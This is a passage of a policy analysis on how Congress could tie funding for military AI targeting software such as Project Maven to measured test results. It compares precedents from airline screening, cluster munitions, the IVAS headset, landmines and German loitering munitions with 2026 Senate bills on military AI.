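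A spending plan shows the committees what the department intends to buy before it commits the money. For Maven, a plan could list the image-recognition models separately from the language models and show how much would go to testing. A related rule in the House draft would bar the whole department from shifting money between programs until it had given the committees a table of what each program received. The secretary could waive the rule by certifying an emergency.

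Committees can object to a plan but can't legally veto it, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can bind the executive branch only by passing a law. Officials often wait for the committees' approval anyway.

Committee reports and explanatory statements contain many more instructions, but these don't legally bind an agency, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). Tables of project amounts can be an exception. The House draft would require the Pentagon to follow certain tables in the explanatory statement "as if the tables were included in the text" of the law. The Pentagon would then have to follow a dollar figure for Maven in one of those tables, but not a sentence elsewhere in the statement telling it to test the software in snow.

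### A withheld $100 million

Suppose Congress provides $400 million in research money for targeting software in fiscal year 2027 and adds this invented clause:

> The Secretary may obligate no more than 75 percent of the funds for this program until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certifies to the congressional defense committees that, in operational testing with the software at the settings units use in combat, the software flagged at least 80 percent of the military vehicles present, and at least 90 percent of the objects it flagged as military vehicles were military vehicles.

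The example clause sets figures for both precision and recall, so the department couldn't satisfy it with a high overall accuracy score. A real clause would also have to specify terrain, weather and a confidence level. Otherwise the department could meet it with a small test in the desert in clear weather.

The fiscal year runs from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027. If the act were law on the first day, the department could start obligating $300 million while $100 million was withheld. If the program committed about $33 million each month, it would use up the $300 million by the end of June. If half the money were withheld, it would run out by the end of March. The percentage withheld therefore works as a deadline for the test. With $100 million withheld and $60 million left over from 2026, the program wouldn't run short until late August, about five weeks before the next year's money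 was due.

Suppose the director's staff test the software in April and find a precision of 93 percent but a recall of only 70 percent, so the director can't certify it. The contractor retrains the model, both figures meet the standard in a second test in July, and the director signs the certificate. The department can then commit the remaining $100 million in August.

If the software keeps failing, the department can still spend the $300 million and use the software in combat, because the clause only withholds the other $100 million. Research money would last two years under the House draft, so the department would have until September 30, 2028 to get the certificate. After that, it couldn't sign new contracts with the withheld money, and five years later the Treasury would cancel whatever was left. Operations money normally lasts only one year, so the same condition on an operations account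 would put pressure on the department much sooner.

The program could also lose access to a quarter of its budget because the test director lacked the staff to run the test, even if nothing was wrong with the software. The House draft provides $127.4 million for the director's work in 2027, about 12 cents of every $1,000 in the bill. The director also serves under the defense secretary, who may strongly want the certificate. Congress could reduce the risk of a lenient test by requiring the full results along with the certificate, so that committee staff or the GAO could check them.

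### Ways around a condition

The invented clause assumes that the software has its own budget line, but the military often buys AI as part of something larger. In August 2025, the Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A buyer can order many kinds of software under an agreement like that, and the budget may not show which of them recommend targets.

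The money for one system can also come from several accounts. Field describes a provision in the 2027 authorization bills that would let the Pentagon pay for software throughout its life from various appropriations. This makes sense because developers keep changing software after troops start using it, so research and maintenance are hard to separate. But a condition on the research account wouldn't cover work paid for from operations money. It might also not cover small purchases, because the House draft would let the department use operations money to buy equipment costing up to $350,000 per item, or $500,000 for some overseas operations. A condition on "any software that recommends targets", regardless of the account used, would be harder to avoid than one on a named budget line.

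The Pentagon can move money from one account to another. The House draft would allow $3 billion in general transfers, which is more than the $2.3 billion the Pentagon requested for Maven and its companion platform. The transfers could pay only for unforeseen military needs of higher priority, and never for an item that Congress had denied. Withholding a quarter of a program's money isn't clearly a denial, so officials might argue that they could fill the gap from another account. Congress could prevent this by capping spending on the program from all sources.

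Even an explicit limit on transfers can fail. In 2019, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border instead of the $5.7 billion he wanted. The Pentagon then used very similar transfer rules to move $2.5 billion toward the barriers. The GAO found the transfers lawful, reasoning that Congress had denied a Department of Homeland Security request, not this use of Pentagon money. A federal appeals court later ruled them unlawful, but the Supreme Court had already let construction continue during the lawsuit.

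**Stopgap funding.** When a fiscal year begins without a full appropriations act, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding at roughly the previous year's level and on the previous year's terms. A new condition takes effect only when the full act becomes law. Fiscal year 2027 began this way, and the December proposal from the U.S. House of Representatives would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027. If the invented program had received the same amount the year before, it would have committed about $185 million by that date, before the fence existed. The test director would then have little more than three months to test the software before the program used up its $300 million.

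In fiscal year 2025, the military operated under a continuing resolution for a full year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

Stopgaps can also delay programs that nobody in Congress meant to slow, because the Pentagon generally can't start new activities under them. This happened in 2022, when the department was splitting up Maven and moving parts of it to its new Chief Digital and AI Office. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported that a stopgap running to mid-December had left the move without funding. Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy chief, called it "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition". The full-year act became law at the end of December, three months into the fiscal year.

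Palmieri had an interest in blaming late appropriations, but the explanation fits how stopgaps work. Congress hadn't judged Maven's accuracy, and the stopgap would have held up the move however accurate the software was. A delay to an AI program is therefore weak evidence that Congress is overseeing it.

In July 2025, Congress provided about $150 billion for defense through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending and tax laws by a simple majority. The law included $145 million to develop AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems. Congress provided the money in broad amounts, without the detailed project tables of an annual act, and it remains available until September 2029. A restriction in an annual bill on funds "in this Act" doesn't cover this money.

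Senate rules help explain why reconciliation laws carry fewer conditions. Any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A requirement to test software before fielding it would be easy to challenge on those grounds.

The Pentagon wanted to use reconciliation again for 2027. It requested $350 billion in new reconciliation money, including funds for drones and critical munitions, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators Concerned With DoD’s Reconciliation Plan For Top FY ‘27 Priorities*. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that one-time money is an unreliable way to pay for continuing needs. Its bill would move nearly $69 billion of these requests into the annual budget, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That would also bring the money under the annual act's rules,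 although the committee's stated concern was stable funding.

A software company can keep improving its product with its own money while Congress withholds government funds. The Antideficiency Act bars agencies from accepting most volunteer services, but it doesn't stop a company from developing a product it hopes to sell. The company may even be able to work for an agency directly if it agrees in writing not to seek payment. Some vendors also charge very little at first. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for a dollar. Withholding a quarter of that price would give Congress little leverage. To control such a tool, Congress would have to restrict its use or the money for the staff and networks that run it.

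### AI in the fiscal 2027 bills

Neither chamber's defense appropriations bill had become law by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version 34 to 27 on June 24, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is a draft dated November 15. Each bill would provide about $1.07 trillion.

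How much of that would pay for AI is hard to work out. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), a summary from the majority, promises "maximum support" for six areas of technology. Applied AI comes first on the list, but without a dollar amount. The clearest related sums are for these organizations:

| Organization | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
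| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones | $1 billion | $3 billion in additional annual funding |
| Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defenses against drones | $1.4 billion | $2 billion in additional funding |
| Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology | $1.1 billion | No comparable figure in the bill highlights |

These sums include aircraft and other hardware, so adding them up wouldn't give a total for AI. The House and Senate figures also aren't fully comparable, since the Senate summary describes its amounts as additions. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans note that the bill spreads the drone money across the military services. That may help each service adapt drones to its own needs, but it makes it harder to write a single condition for all of the money.

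Neither the House majority's summary nor the minority's, the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense*, mentions Maven. *Defense* criticizes a $1 billion cut that Hegseth could spread across the department without consulting Congress, and says the cut rests on a "false assumption" that AI tools will save money. If the Democrats are right about the bill, its most specific AI figure is for savings the department has not yet achieved.

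The Senate Appropriations Committee lists drone and counter-drone technology among its priorities in the introduction to its November explanatory statement, alongside munitions, missile defense and shipbuilding, but doesn't list AI separately. The committee criticizes the military's "slow and incomplete application" of lessons from modern battlefields and says it has added new budget and reporting requirements. The Senate's authorization bill contains more than a dozen provisions on AI, according to Field, but that bill doesn't supply the money.

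None of the first 49 general provisions in the June House draft makes funding depend on a measured level of performance. The closest is a condition on multiyear contracts for new low-cost missiles, including some hypersonic ones. At least 30 days before awarding such a contract, the defense secretary would have to certify that the missile had completed operational testing. The condition sets no minimum test result, so a missile could meet it even after failing the tests. Congress could turn the clause into a performance condition by adding a required hit rate and having the test director sign the certificate.

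The same draft orders the GAO to conduct quarterly reviews of the performance of the military's electronic health record program. Congress could order the same reviews of Maven in one sentence. These reviews wouldn't block any money, but they would give the committees regular figures on which to base a fence.

### Whether withheld money delays the fixes

The Pentagon usually objects that fences withhold money from the people who could fix the problem. If the software fails in snow, for example, its developers need money to collect and label new images. A fence could delay that work and leave units using the old version for longer, so it could cause more of the wrong strikes it was meant to prevent.

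This is a good argument against the invented clause, which withholds $100 million without specifying which work should wait. Suppose the $400 million consists of $200 million to run the software, $80 million to test and retrain it, and $120 million to extend it to new units. Congress could withhold the whole $100 million from the expansion. The developers could then keep working on the fault, while the military would have only $20 million to spread the faulty version.

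A narrower fence also puts less pressure on the department, which might not mind waiting a year to add users. Some units that have to wait may be using slower or less accurate methods. The department would also have a reason to send the software to a new command and call the expansion a trial. To notice this, committees would need a spending plan and staff who understood it well enough to question it.

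The 2025 reconciliation money gives some reason to doubt that conditions are the main cause of delay. It came with fewer conditions than annual appropriations, yet the Senate Appropriations Committee found that the Pentagon committed and spent it more slowly. Almost a year after the law passed, the Pentagon had obligated only half. The comparison is rough because the money is available for four years and much of it went to new projects, which take time to set up.

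Delay is more serious when the test never happens. The test director may not have the staff to run it, or the program office may keep postponing the test because it expects to fail. Congress could guard against both by setting a date by which the director must either report the results or explain in writing why there are none.

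## Earlier cases in which money or use depended on test results

Congress's fullest attempt to make the use of software depend on its error rate concerned airline passenger screening. In 2003, it barred the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, from deploying a new screening program, the second Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS II), until the GAO reported that the program met a list of criteria. Like a targeting support system, the software would pick out a few suspects from a very large number of harmless people, and officials would act on the result.

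### From CAPPS II to Secure Flight

CAPPS II would have taken each passenger's name, address, phone number and date of birth, checked them against commercial databases to confirm identity, and used government data to assign a risk level. Passengers rated high-risk could have missed their flight or been met by police at the gate.

Section 519 of the homeland security appropriations act for fiscal year 2004 forbade spending on the system "on other than a test basis" until the GAO had reported that it met eight criteria. One was that errors in the databases "will not produce a large number of false positives". Another was that TSA had stress-tested the search tools and shown they were accurate. The others covered requirements such as privacy, protection from hackers and a way for passengers to appeal.

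The law gave no figure for "a large number". US airlines carried close to two million passengers a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would have wrongly flagged about 2,000 people daily. Critics could have objected to 730,000 mistakes a year even if TSA considered them a tiny share of passengers. But the exception for testing was well designed, because it preserved funding for the work needed to meet the condition.

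President George W. Bush signed the act but objected to this section. He said he would treat the requirement as advisory because an arm of Congress couldn't stop the executive branch from carrying out a law. He cited the same Supreme Court decision that prevents committees from vetoing spending plans. His administration never deployed CAPPS II, so it never tested that position.

The GAO published its first findings in February 2004. TSA had fully met one of the eight criteria by setting up an internal oversight board. According to the GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004), testing was behind schedule, largely because TSA couldn't get passenger data from the airlines, which were worried about privacy. A few months earlier, JetBlue had caused an outcry by admitting that it had given a Pentagon contractor the records of more than a million passengers. In March, the GAO told Congress that TSA had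 postponed the system's first use with a single airline and not set a new date.

In March 2004 testimony, GAO also warned of two problems that an error rate wouldn't measure: a terrorist could use a stolen identity to get past the system, and officials might expand the program beyond its original purpose.

The Department of Homeland Security canceled CAPPS II in the summer of 2004 and replaced it with Secure Flight, a simpler program that compared passengers' details with the government's terrorist watch lists. The funding condition was only one of the reasons. Privacy groups on the left and right opposed CAPPS II, and without the airlines' data TSA might have given up anyway. But the condition kept the department from deploying the system before answering questions about its accuracy.

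Congress then applied the condition to Secure Flight and any successor, so TSA couldn't avoid it by renaming the program. Congress also added two criteria, for a total of ten, and barred TSA from developing algorithms to assign risk to people who weren't on a watch list.

Secure Flight took more than four years to meet Congress's conditions. In March 2005, the GAO found that TSA hadn't settled the system's requirements or designed the procedures for stress testing it. TSA suspended the program in early 2006 to rework it. By 2008, the law required both a certificate from the secretary of homeland security and a report from the GAO. The department certified in September 2008 that the program met all ten conditions, but the GAO initially concluded that it generally had not achieved five of them.

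The department and the GAO assessed the same program against the same list, and the department passed it on twice as many points, which is good evidence for having an independent judge. After TSA did more work, the GAO counted six conditions as generally achieved by late January 2009 and three as conditionally achieved, meaning that TSA still had to carry out its plans for those three. By April, the GAO counted nine as generally achieved and one as conditionally achieved. The last condition, on cost estimates and program plans, stayed open until April 2010, according to Nextgov's *GAO on board with Secure Flight plans* (2010).

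TSA began using Secure Flight in early 2009, before it met the final condition. Airlines sent in passenger data, and the system cleared each person, selected them for extra screening or barred them from flying, according to Nextgov's *TSA improves program to check airline passengers against terrorist list* (2009).

As in its audits of the Pentagon, the GAO mostly judged whether TSA had followed a sound process. It listed the main activities that each condition called for, found the relevant federal guidance and best practices, and checked TSA's documents and explanations against them. *GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight*, a commentary from the civil liberties project Papers, Please!, objected that the GAO had defined the conditions very differently from what Congress seemed to mean, starting with due process for passengers. The criticism has some merit, since Congress had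 written "a large number of false positives" without a figure and the GAO had to decide what would meet the condition.

The conditions also didn't require TSA to keep checking the system's accuracy. In 2009, GAO noted that the agency had no plans to reassess its name matching periodically. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) still recommended that TSA do more to determine whether the program was effective. TSA lacked timely and reliable information on all known matching errors. It had also expanded Secure Flight beyond the watch-list matching that GAO had approved. The program now sorted passengers into risk categories, which brought it closer to what Congress had stopped in 2004.

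A condition that keeps an unproven system out of use also prolongs the old method, which in this case was poor. Until Secure Flight took over, airlines checked the watch lists themselves, often by crude name matching. Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing in 2004 that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because his name resembled one on a list.

### Cluster munitions and the 1 percent rule

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. Since late 2007, Congress has used appropriations acts to restrict exports of the less reliable types. The wording in use since 2009 bars the United States from selling or transferring cluster munitions unless, "after arming", no more than 1 percent of the submunitions fail to explode "across the range of intended operational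 environments". The recipient must also agree to use the munitions only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present.

This measure is much clearer than the one for CAPPS II because it gives a figure and rules out testing only in easy conditions. But the words "after arming" exclude submunitions that never armed, which are less likely to explode when touched but still litter a field. The law also doesn't say who must run the tests or how many submunitions they must drop.

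The United States could export the Sensor Fuzed Weapon because its maker, Textron, said that less than 1 percent of its submunitions failed. Saudi Arabia was among the buyers. Human Rights Watch investigated attacks in Yemen in 2015 and found unexploded submunitions from the weapon. These duds cast doubt on whether results from a test range would hold in Yemen, though they couldn't establish a failure rate because investigators didn't know how many submunitions had worked. The Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia in 2016.

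The cluster artillery shells the United States sent to Ukraine in 2023 didn't meet the standard even by the Pentagon's figures. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, told reporters in July that the department would send only shells with a dud rate of 2.35 percent or less, as measured in five tests between 1998 and 2020. The department didn't publish the test reports. Earlier Pentagon figures had put the rate for similar grenades at 14 percent or more, and people who clear explosives after wars have reported rates of 10 to 30 percent for cluster munitions.

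One of these shells, the M864, carries 72 grenades. A thousand M864s would leave 720 unexploded grenades at the legal limit of 1 percent, about 1,700 at the Pentagon's 2.35 percent and about 10,000 at 14 percent. The rates can differ this much because a fuze that works on hard, level ground may fail in mud, snow or trees, or after decades in storage. Commanders planning where to send troops, or farmers deciding when to plow, would need the rate for the ground they plan to use.

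Both figures were above the limit, so the dispute over the rate didn't affect the legal outcome. The 1 percent rule contained no waiver, so President Biden used section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, which lets the president provide military aid despite restrictions in other laws after finding that US security requires it. That same month, the House voted down an attempt to block further transfers, 147 to 276.

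Biden had serious reasons to use the waiver, which exists for cases like this. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, Russia was already using cluster munitions there with reported dud rates of 30 to 40 percent, and Ukraine promised in writing to keep the US munitions out of cities and record where it fired them. But the rule was effective mostly in ordinary times, when it kept unreliable cluster munitions out of routine arms sales, and Biden waived it during a war in which a US partner wanted to use a great many of them.

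The Pentagon had a similar standard for its own forces and relaxed it in much the same way. In 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 the military would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 the department still lacked enough replacements, so it dropped the deadline and kept the old stocks available.

### The Army's IVAS headset

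The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, was a military version of Microsoft's HoloLens headset. It was supposed to show soldiers maps, night vision and the positions of other troops. In 2021, the Army agreed to buy as many as 120,000 headsets over ten years for up to $21.9 billion.

The Pentagon's inspector general warned in April 2022 that the Army could waste money if it bought headsets soldiers didn't want to use. The Army had been surveying soldiers, but the inspector general found that the program hadn't defined how much user acceptance was enough.

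Soldiers used the headset in an operational test that spring. The test director reported that most of them had at least one physical symptom, such as a headache, nausea or eyestrain. Among those who felt discomfort, more than 80 percent had symptoms within three hours. The soldiers also hit fewer targets, and took longer to do it, than with their existing equipment. This comparison was the most useful result for a buyer, because it showed that the headset could make a unit worse at fighting.

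Congress responded in the fiscal year 2023 appropriations act by refusing the Army's request for about $400 million to buy as many as 6,900 headsets. It instead provided $40 million to develop a better version. With a cut that large, Congress didn't need to write an accuracy threshold or a certificate into the law.

The Army sent early headsets to training units and ordered a new version with better weight distribution and a display on a hinged visor that soldiers could flip up. It planned new tests with soldiers before deciding on large orders. Soldiers liked the new version better in a 2023 assessment, but the program still didn't reach mass production. Microsoft handed the program over to Anduril in 2025, and later that year the Army paid Anduril and another company, Rivet, to develop competing successors.

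The cut probably helped prompt the redesign, but the Army had already seen the test results and gave Microsoft a $125 million order for the redesign in December 2022, just before the appropriations act became law. The cut's main effect was to stop the Army from buying thousands of the old model in the meantime.

User surveys are a much better test of a headset like IVAS than of targeting software like Maven. Problems with IVAS were unusually easy to detect because a soldier with a headache could report it on a survey. An analyst using Maven gets no such warning when the software labels a water tank as a missile launcher, and may rate the tool highly because it saves time.

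### The landmine moratorium that never began

In 1996, Congress barred US forces from using antipersonnel landmines, a weapon they already had, for one year. The ban, in Section 580 of the 1996 foreign operations appropriations act, was to start three years after the law took effect. It exempted marked and guarded minefields along international borders and in demilitarized zones. The amendment came from Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, and the Senate had backed it 67 to 27 the year before.

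Congress had already judged that the mines killed too many civilians, and it required no test or certification. Compliance depended only on whether US forces used them.

The three-year delay, meant to give the military time to adapt, also gave opponents time to undo the law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that they needed mines to defend South Korea, including outside the demilitarized zone, where the exception didn't apply. In May 1998, the Clinton administration promised Leahy that the United States would join the international treaty banning such mines by 2006 if it could find suitable alternatives, and Leahy accepted a presidential waiver of the moratorium. Congress put the waiver into the defense authorization act that became law that October, and the moratorium, due to begin in February 1999, never restrained US forces.

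Leahy's side got little in return. The promise depended on finding alternatives, President George W. Bush abandoned the goal of joining the treaty in 2004, and the United States still hasn't joined. The episode is weak evidence about performance tests, but it shows what can happen when Congress restricts a weapon already in use and the restriction doesn't take effect until much later.

### Trainee pilots and the T-7

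The defense bill that House leaders put forward in December 2026 contains a narrower restriction. Section 238 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would bar trainee pilots from operating the Air Force's new T-7 jet "pending testing and corrective actions". The T-7 is to replace the T-38, a trainer about 60 years old.

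The T-7A has had safety problems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it has been delayed repeatedly, and the Air Force disclosed in 2021 that it could rock from side to side when its nose was high relative to the airflow. In June 2026, developmental and operational testers took part in the same flight for the first time (Ryan, 2026, *T-7A Completes First Joint Test Sortie*). In November, the Air Force finished the last rocket-sled test of the escape system, which simulated an ejection at 550 knots, but final qualification was still to come (Comoglio, 2026, *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*).

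*Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reported that the jet could formally enter service in 2027. If the bill becomes law in this form, Congress will have acted before any student depends on the plane. The ban applies to the people least able to handle a fault. Experienced pilots could keep flying the jet and finding its problems, so the ban wouldn't prevent the tests needed to lift it.

### Germany's loitering munitions

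In Germany, the defense ministry has to bring every arms contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The finance ministry submits a paper on each contract, and the committee votes on it. The committee can refuse a single contract without passing a law, which US committees can't legally do.

The committee has little time to use that power on any one weapon. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), the committee's agenda for February 25, 2026, lists 25 items, including six military contracts above the €25 million limit, two of them for loitering munitions. Under another item, the committee could release €70.6 million for a class of frigates from an earlier spending lock. The German lock works like a fence, except that lawmakers themselves decide whether to release the money.

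Loitering munitions are drones that carry a warhead, circle over an area to look for a target and then crash into it. In the German systems, AI helps analyze the sensor data and proposes targets, and a human operator has to approve the attack (Defense News, 2026). The committee approved a €268 million contract with each of two startups, Helsing for its HX-2 and Stark Defence for its Virtus. The first drones are due to go to a German brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

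Lawmakers also cut the ministry's ceiling for later purchases from €4.3 billion to €2 billion, according to Reuters, as relayed by DroneXL (February 2026). Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports a cap of €1 billion for each contract, beyond which the ministry needs a new vote. The committee added reporting requirements, and the contracts let the government cancel if a manufacturer fails its qualification tests. Lawmakers wanted these protections partly because the military planned to save time by training soldiers on the drones while it was still testing them.

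None of the reported conditions includes a minimum hit rate, although hit rates had featured heavily in the public argument. DroneXL (October 2025) cites a Financial Times finding that the Virtus missed in all four of its attempts in trials with British and German forces. According to The Jerusalem Post, two of the misses were in Kenya and two in Germany, where one drone veered off course and its battery caught fire. In December 2025, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's top military officer, rejected the criticism and put the chance of a hit in recent tests above 90 percent. Kohanets and Frolova, relaying another outlet's report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, say the figure is for Helsing's HX-2 but don't give the number of trials.

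The four misses show that the Virtus's hit rate wasn't close to 90 percent at the time, but they are too few to show much more. A drone that hits half its targets would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time, and one that hits a quarter would do so 32 percent of the time. Stark may also have improved the drone before the committee voted. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg in January that both startups' drones had performed well in tests over the previous months (DroneXL, January 2026).

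The best published count comes from a US Army exercise in June 2026, after the vote. The HX-2 hit its target in 15 of 17 engagements and narrowly missed in the other two, according to Army Recognition (2026). That is a hit rate of 88 percent, but with only 17 engagements the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 99 percent.

Hitting targets may be much harder in combat than in tests. The German military apparently expects loitering munitions to hit at least 25 percent of the time under battle conditions, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), which also reported that a first series of live-warhead trials had gone well. At 25 percent, a unit would need about eight drones for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. An enemy can jam drones or shoot them down, so the gap between 90 percent in tests and 25 percent in combat doesn't necessarily mean that the tests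 were dishonest. Pflüger (2026), in *Kamikazedrohnen für die Bundeswehr*, an article for a German institute critical of the military, cites reports of problems with the HX-2 in Ukraine and quotes a prediction that the drone's test results would carry over to the battlefield, even under electronic attack.

A hit rate is also the wrong measure for the AI that proposes targets, since hitting a civilian truck would raise it. No precision or recall figures for either drone appear to be public.

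The committee's handling of a third supplier gives some reason to doubt how strictly it relied on test results. Bloomberg's sources said in January that Rheinmetall, Germany's largest defense company, had failed to produce a working demonstrator. In February, Rheinmetall announced a successful demonstration. Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' lead member on defense spending, told Defense News that its contract would get the same spending plan because "we want to treat everybody equally". Committee members hadn't been told prices or quantities before a contract of about €300 million came up, according to a Spiegel report cited by junge Welt. Particle.news' *Germany Approves Rheinmetall Loitering Munitions for Bundeswehr Brigade in Lithuania* reports that the committee approved the contract, with purchases in stages.

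Buying in stages still lets the committee refuse the next batch if a drone does badly with the brigade in Lithuania. By then, the committee should have results from ordinary soldiers as well as from the manufacturer and the test range.

### How the cases compare

The T-7 provision isn't law yet, so it has no results to compare. The other cases differ as follows.

| Case | Clear measure? | Independent judge? | How officials could avoid the rule | Already in use? | What happened |
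|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPPS II and Secure Flight | No, a list of criteria without an error rate | Yes, the GAO | No waiver, though the president called the first version advisory | No | The first system never launched, and the second took until 2009 |
| Cluster munitions | Yes, 1 percent unexploded | No, the law names nobody | A presidential power in another law | Yes | The rule limited routine exports but not the 2023 transfers |
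| IVAS | No figure in the law, but a comparison with existing equipment in the test | Yes, the test director | The Army would have had to find other money | Not in combat units | The Army redesigned the headset |
| Landmine moratorium | Yes, no use outside the exceptions | Not needed | A waiver that Congress added before the start date | Yes | The moratorium never took effect |
| German loitering munitions | No minimum hit rate reported | Partly, since the military tests and lawmakers vote | Another committee vote | No | Germany bought first batches and limited later ones |

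A clear measure didn't decide the outcome in any of these cases. The cluster munitions rule had the most exact figure, and the president set it aside when the shells failed to meet it. The criteria for CAPPS II were vague, yet the system never screened a passenger. The vagueness didn't make the rule powerless, but it later forced the GAO to decide for itself what the criteria for Secure Flight meant.

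Who judged the results mattered more, at least for Secure Flight. If the department's certification had been enough, TSA could have gone ahead in September 2008 with five conditions unmet. The test director's report on IVAS likewise gave lawmakers evidence that didn't come from the Army office buying the headset. For cluster munitions, the Pentagon supplied both the shells and the figures, and outsiders couldn't check the 2.35 percent figure.

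In both cases where the rule did not hold, the weapon was already in military stocks, senior officials said they needed it to fight or deter a war, and the president had a waiver. There are too few cases to tell which of these factors weakened the rule most. The factors also tend to occur together, because commanders who rely on a weapon will press for a waiver and can usually describe an emergency in which they would need the weapon. Passengers and airlines were not similarly attached to CAPPS II, and soldiers welcomed the end of the first IVAS.

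Maven is closer to the landmines than to CAPPS II because commands across the military already rely on it. They would therefore have strong reasons to resist a rule that ended its use. A restriction on a new model, or on units that don't have the software yet, would meet less resistance. Section 238 is similarly limited, since it would keep students out of the T-7 without grounding the plane.

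## Barring or suspending use until a system meets a standard

Congress can bar the military from using a system until it passes a test, or it can suspend a system that troops already use. A bar before first use is much easier to enforce, because developers who want approval have a reason to produce evidence. If the test takes too long, the military still has whatever it was using before.

Suspending a system takes away something people depend on. The 20-person Army cell that used Maven to match a staff of 2,000 couldn't quickly return to the old method, because it would need 1,980 more people. A suspension also requires someone to notice that the system has become unreliable, and the users best placed to notice are the ones who would lose it. The burden of proof also tends to shift from developers, who have to show that a system works before it can be used, to critics, who usually have to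 show that a system already in use doesn't work.

Congress could avoid part of this problem by requiring each new version of a model, which developers may replace every few months, to pass a test before units use it. If an update failed, units could keep using the previous version without shutting down the whole platform.

### What the 2026 bills would require

Just Security compared six Senate bills on military AI from 2026. Most call for testing, but only one sets a maximum error rate. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced that bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, in March. It would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The defense secretary could waive the ban for a particular system for up to a year at a time, but would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver. The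 secretary would also have to certify that the system was no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people were to make errors in equivalent work under equivalent conditions. Congress would receive the certificate and the test results within five days.

The words "equivalent conditions" are the best part of the clause, because a weapon that fails in snow couldn't meet the standard with its score in sunshine. They also require someone to measure how well people do in snow, which the public figures on Maven leave out. "Commander intent" is a weaker standard, because a weapon that destroyed a school listed as a barracks in an old database would still have done what the commander intended. The test results sent to Congress would also have to cover misidentified targets, which partly makes up for this.

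The error-rate condition applies only to autonomous weapons that need a waiver. Maven wouldn't need one, because people approve its targets.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on the committees that fund and authorize defense, proposed requiring systems to pass reviews at two stages in their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Before prototyping or formal development, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering would check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and comes with a test plan. The same official would check the system again before fielding. The test director would have to make sure the system worked in realistic conditions, whichever way it was purchased, including through the fast-track projects that the director's office now often doesn't oversee.

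The under secretary is not a neutral judge. Emil Michael, who held the post when the bill appeared, has "staunchly advocated" for military AI, according to Responsible Statecraft. The bill also sets no minimum performance for either gate. Approval would last three years, a long time for software, and would also cover "substantially similar" variants. Once approval expired, the Pentagon would have to review the system "as if it had not been deployed", but the bill doesn't say that troops must stop using it in the meantime.

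The Coons-Reed bill would let the secretary exempt a weapon that no person continuously monitors after finding it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than approved alternatives that people do supervise. The bill's text applies the exemption to unsupervised weapons, although Just Security's summary suggests that the exempt weapons would be supervised. The exemption is sensible in principle, since requiring supervision could lead to more deaths if the unsupervised weapon hit fewer wrong targets. But the bill doesn't specify how to measure safety, how much safer the weapon must be or how sure the secretary must be. An exempt weapon would also appear to fall outside the three-year renewals and the test director's checks, so nobody would have to confirm that it was still safer after an update.

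Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* addresses targeting support systems most clearly. It would classify software that recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence" and require a senior official to approve it in writing before its first operational use. The Pentagon would have to test the software under realistic conditions first, but the bill sets no minimum level of performance, so the official could approve software that had done badly. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice, though in extraordinary circumstances the notice could come 48 hours after the first use. Because these duties apply to initial deployment, they probably wouldn't cover the current Maven. The bill would also require that the people responsible for such software be able to pause it, which would let commanders suspend its use, but it doesn't specify when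 they should.

Coverage is less certain in the other bills. The Coons-Reed bill refers to "artificial intelligence capabilities" throughout, but it exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so the Pentagon could argue that Maven is exempt. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) covers AI that would "prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", but only as part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. This matters because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues, the spread of AI into a wider range of operations is the most urgent issue, ahead of autonomy itself.

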